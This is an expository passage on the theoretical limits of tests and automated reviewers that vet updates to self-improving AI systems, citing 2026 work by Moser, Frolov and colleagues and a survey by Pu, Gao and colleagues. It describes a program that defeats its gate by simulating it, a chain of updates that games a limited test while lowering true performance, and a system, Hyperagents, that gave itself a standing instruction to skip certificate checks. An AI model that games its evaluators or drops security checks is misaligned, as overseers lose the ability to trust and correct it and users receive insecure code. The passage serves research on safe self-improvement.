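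Moser, Frolov and colleagues (2026), in *The Self-Improvement Problem*, prove a different limit. It applies to any gate, such as a set of tests or an automated reviewer, that always finishes and either accepts or rejects a proposed update. No such gate can accept every real improvement and nothing else, because a proposed program can contain a copy of the gate and run it on the program's own code. The program then behaves badly if the gate accepts it and well if the gate rejects it, so the gate is wrong either way. The limit still holds if the gate uses randomness, or if it only has to find one improvement on a list that contains some.

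As Moser and colleagues acknowledge, the first part of this is close to Rice's theorem, which Steinhardt and Fallenstein had argued about in 2013. It does not change the tiling problem. A gate can avoid every bad update if it is allowed to reject some good ones, a limitation Schmidhuber had already accepted for the Gödel machine. The Löbian obstacle affects even such a gate when the update would replace the gate itself.

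Moser and colleagues' result about limited testing is more relevant to systems in use. If the gate only has to measure how a program performs within a fixed time, it can run every candidate and choose correctly. But they construct a chain of updates in which each one passes the gate by raising the score on the limited test, yet lowers the true score.

Hyperagents is a system that can rewrite both the agent that performs tasks and the procedure that improves that agent. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (Pu, Gao and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, describes an experiment in which researchers gave Hyperagents tasks that used self-signed security certificates. The system added a standing instruction to skip certificate checks. Later versions inherited the instruction and wrote insecure code for unrelated, harmless tasks, even after further rounds of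 improvement on clean data.

Pu and colleagues look for evidence, rather than proof, that successors are trustworthy. They warn that a change to the improvement procedure can invalidate earlier checks, so developers have to reassess the safeguards as well as the system. In the studies they reviewed, researchers who tested a revised improvement procedure mainly measured whether it made the system more capable, and paid less attention to whether safety constraints survived or people could still intervene.
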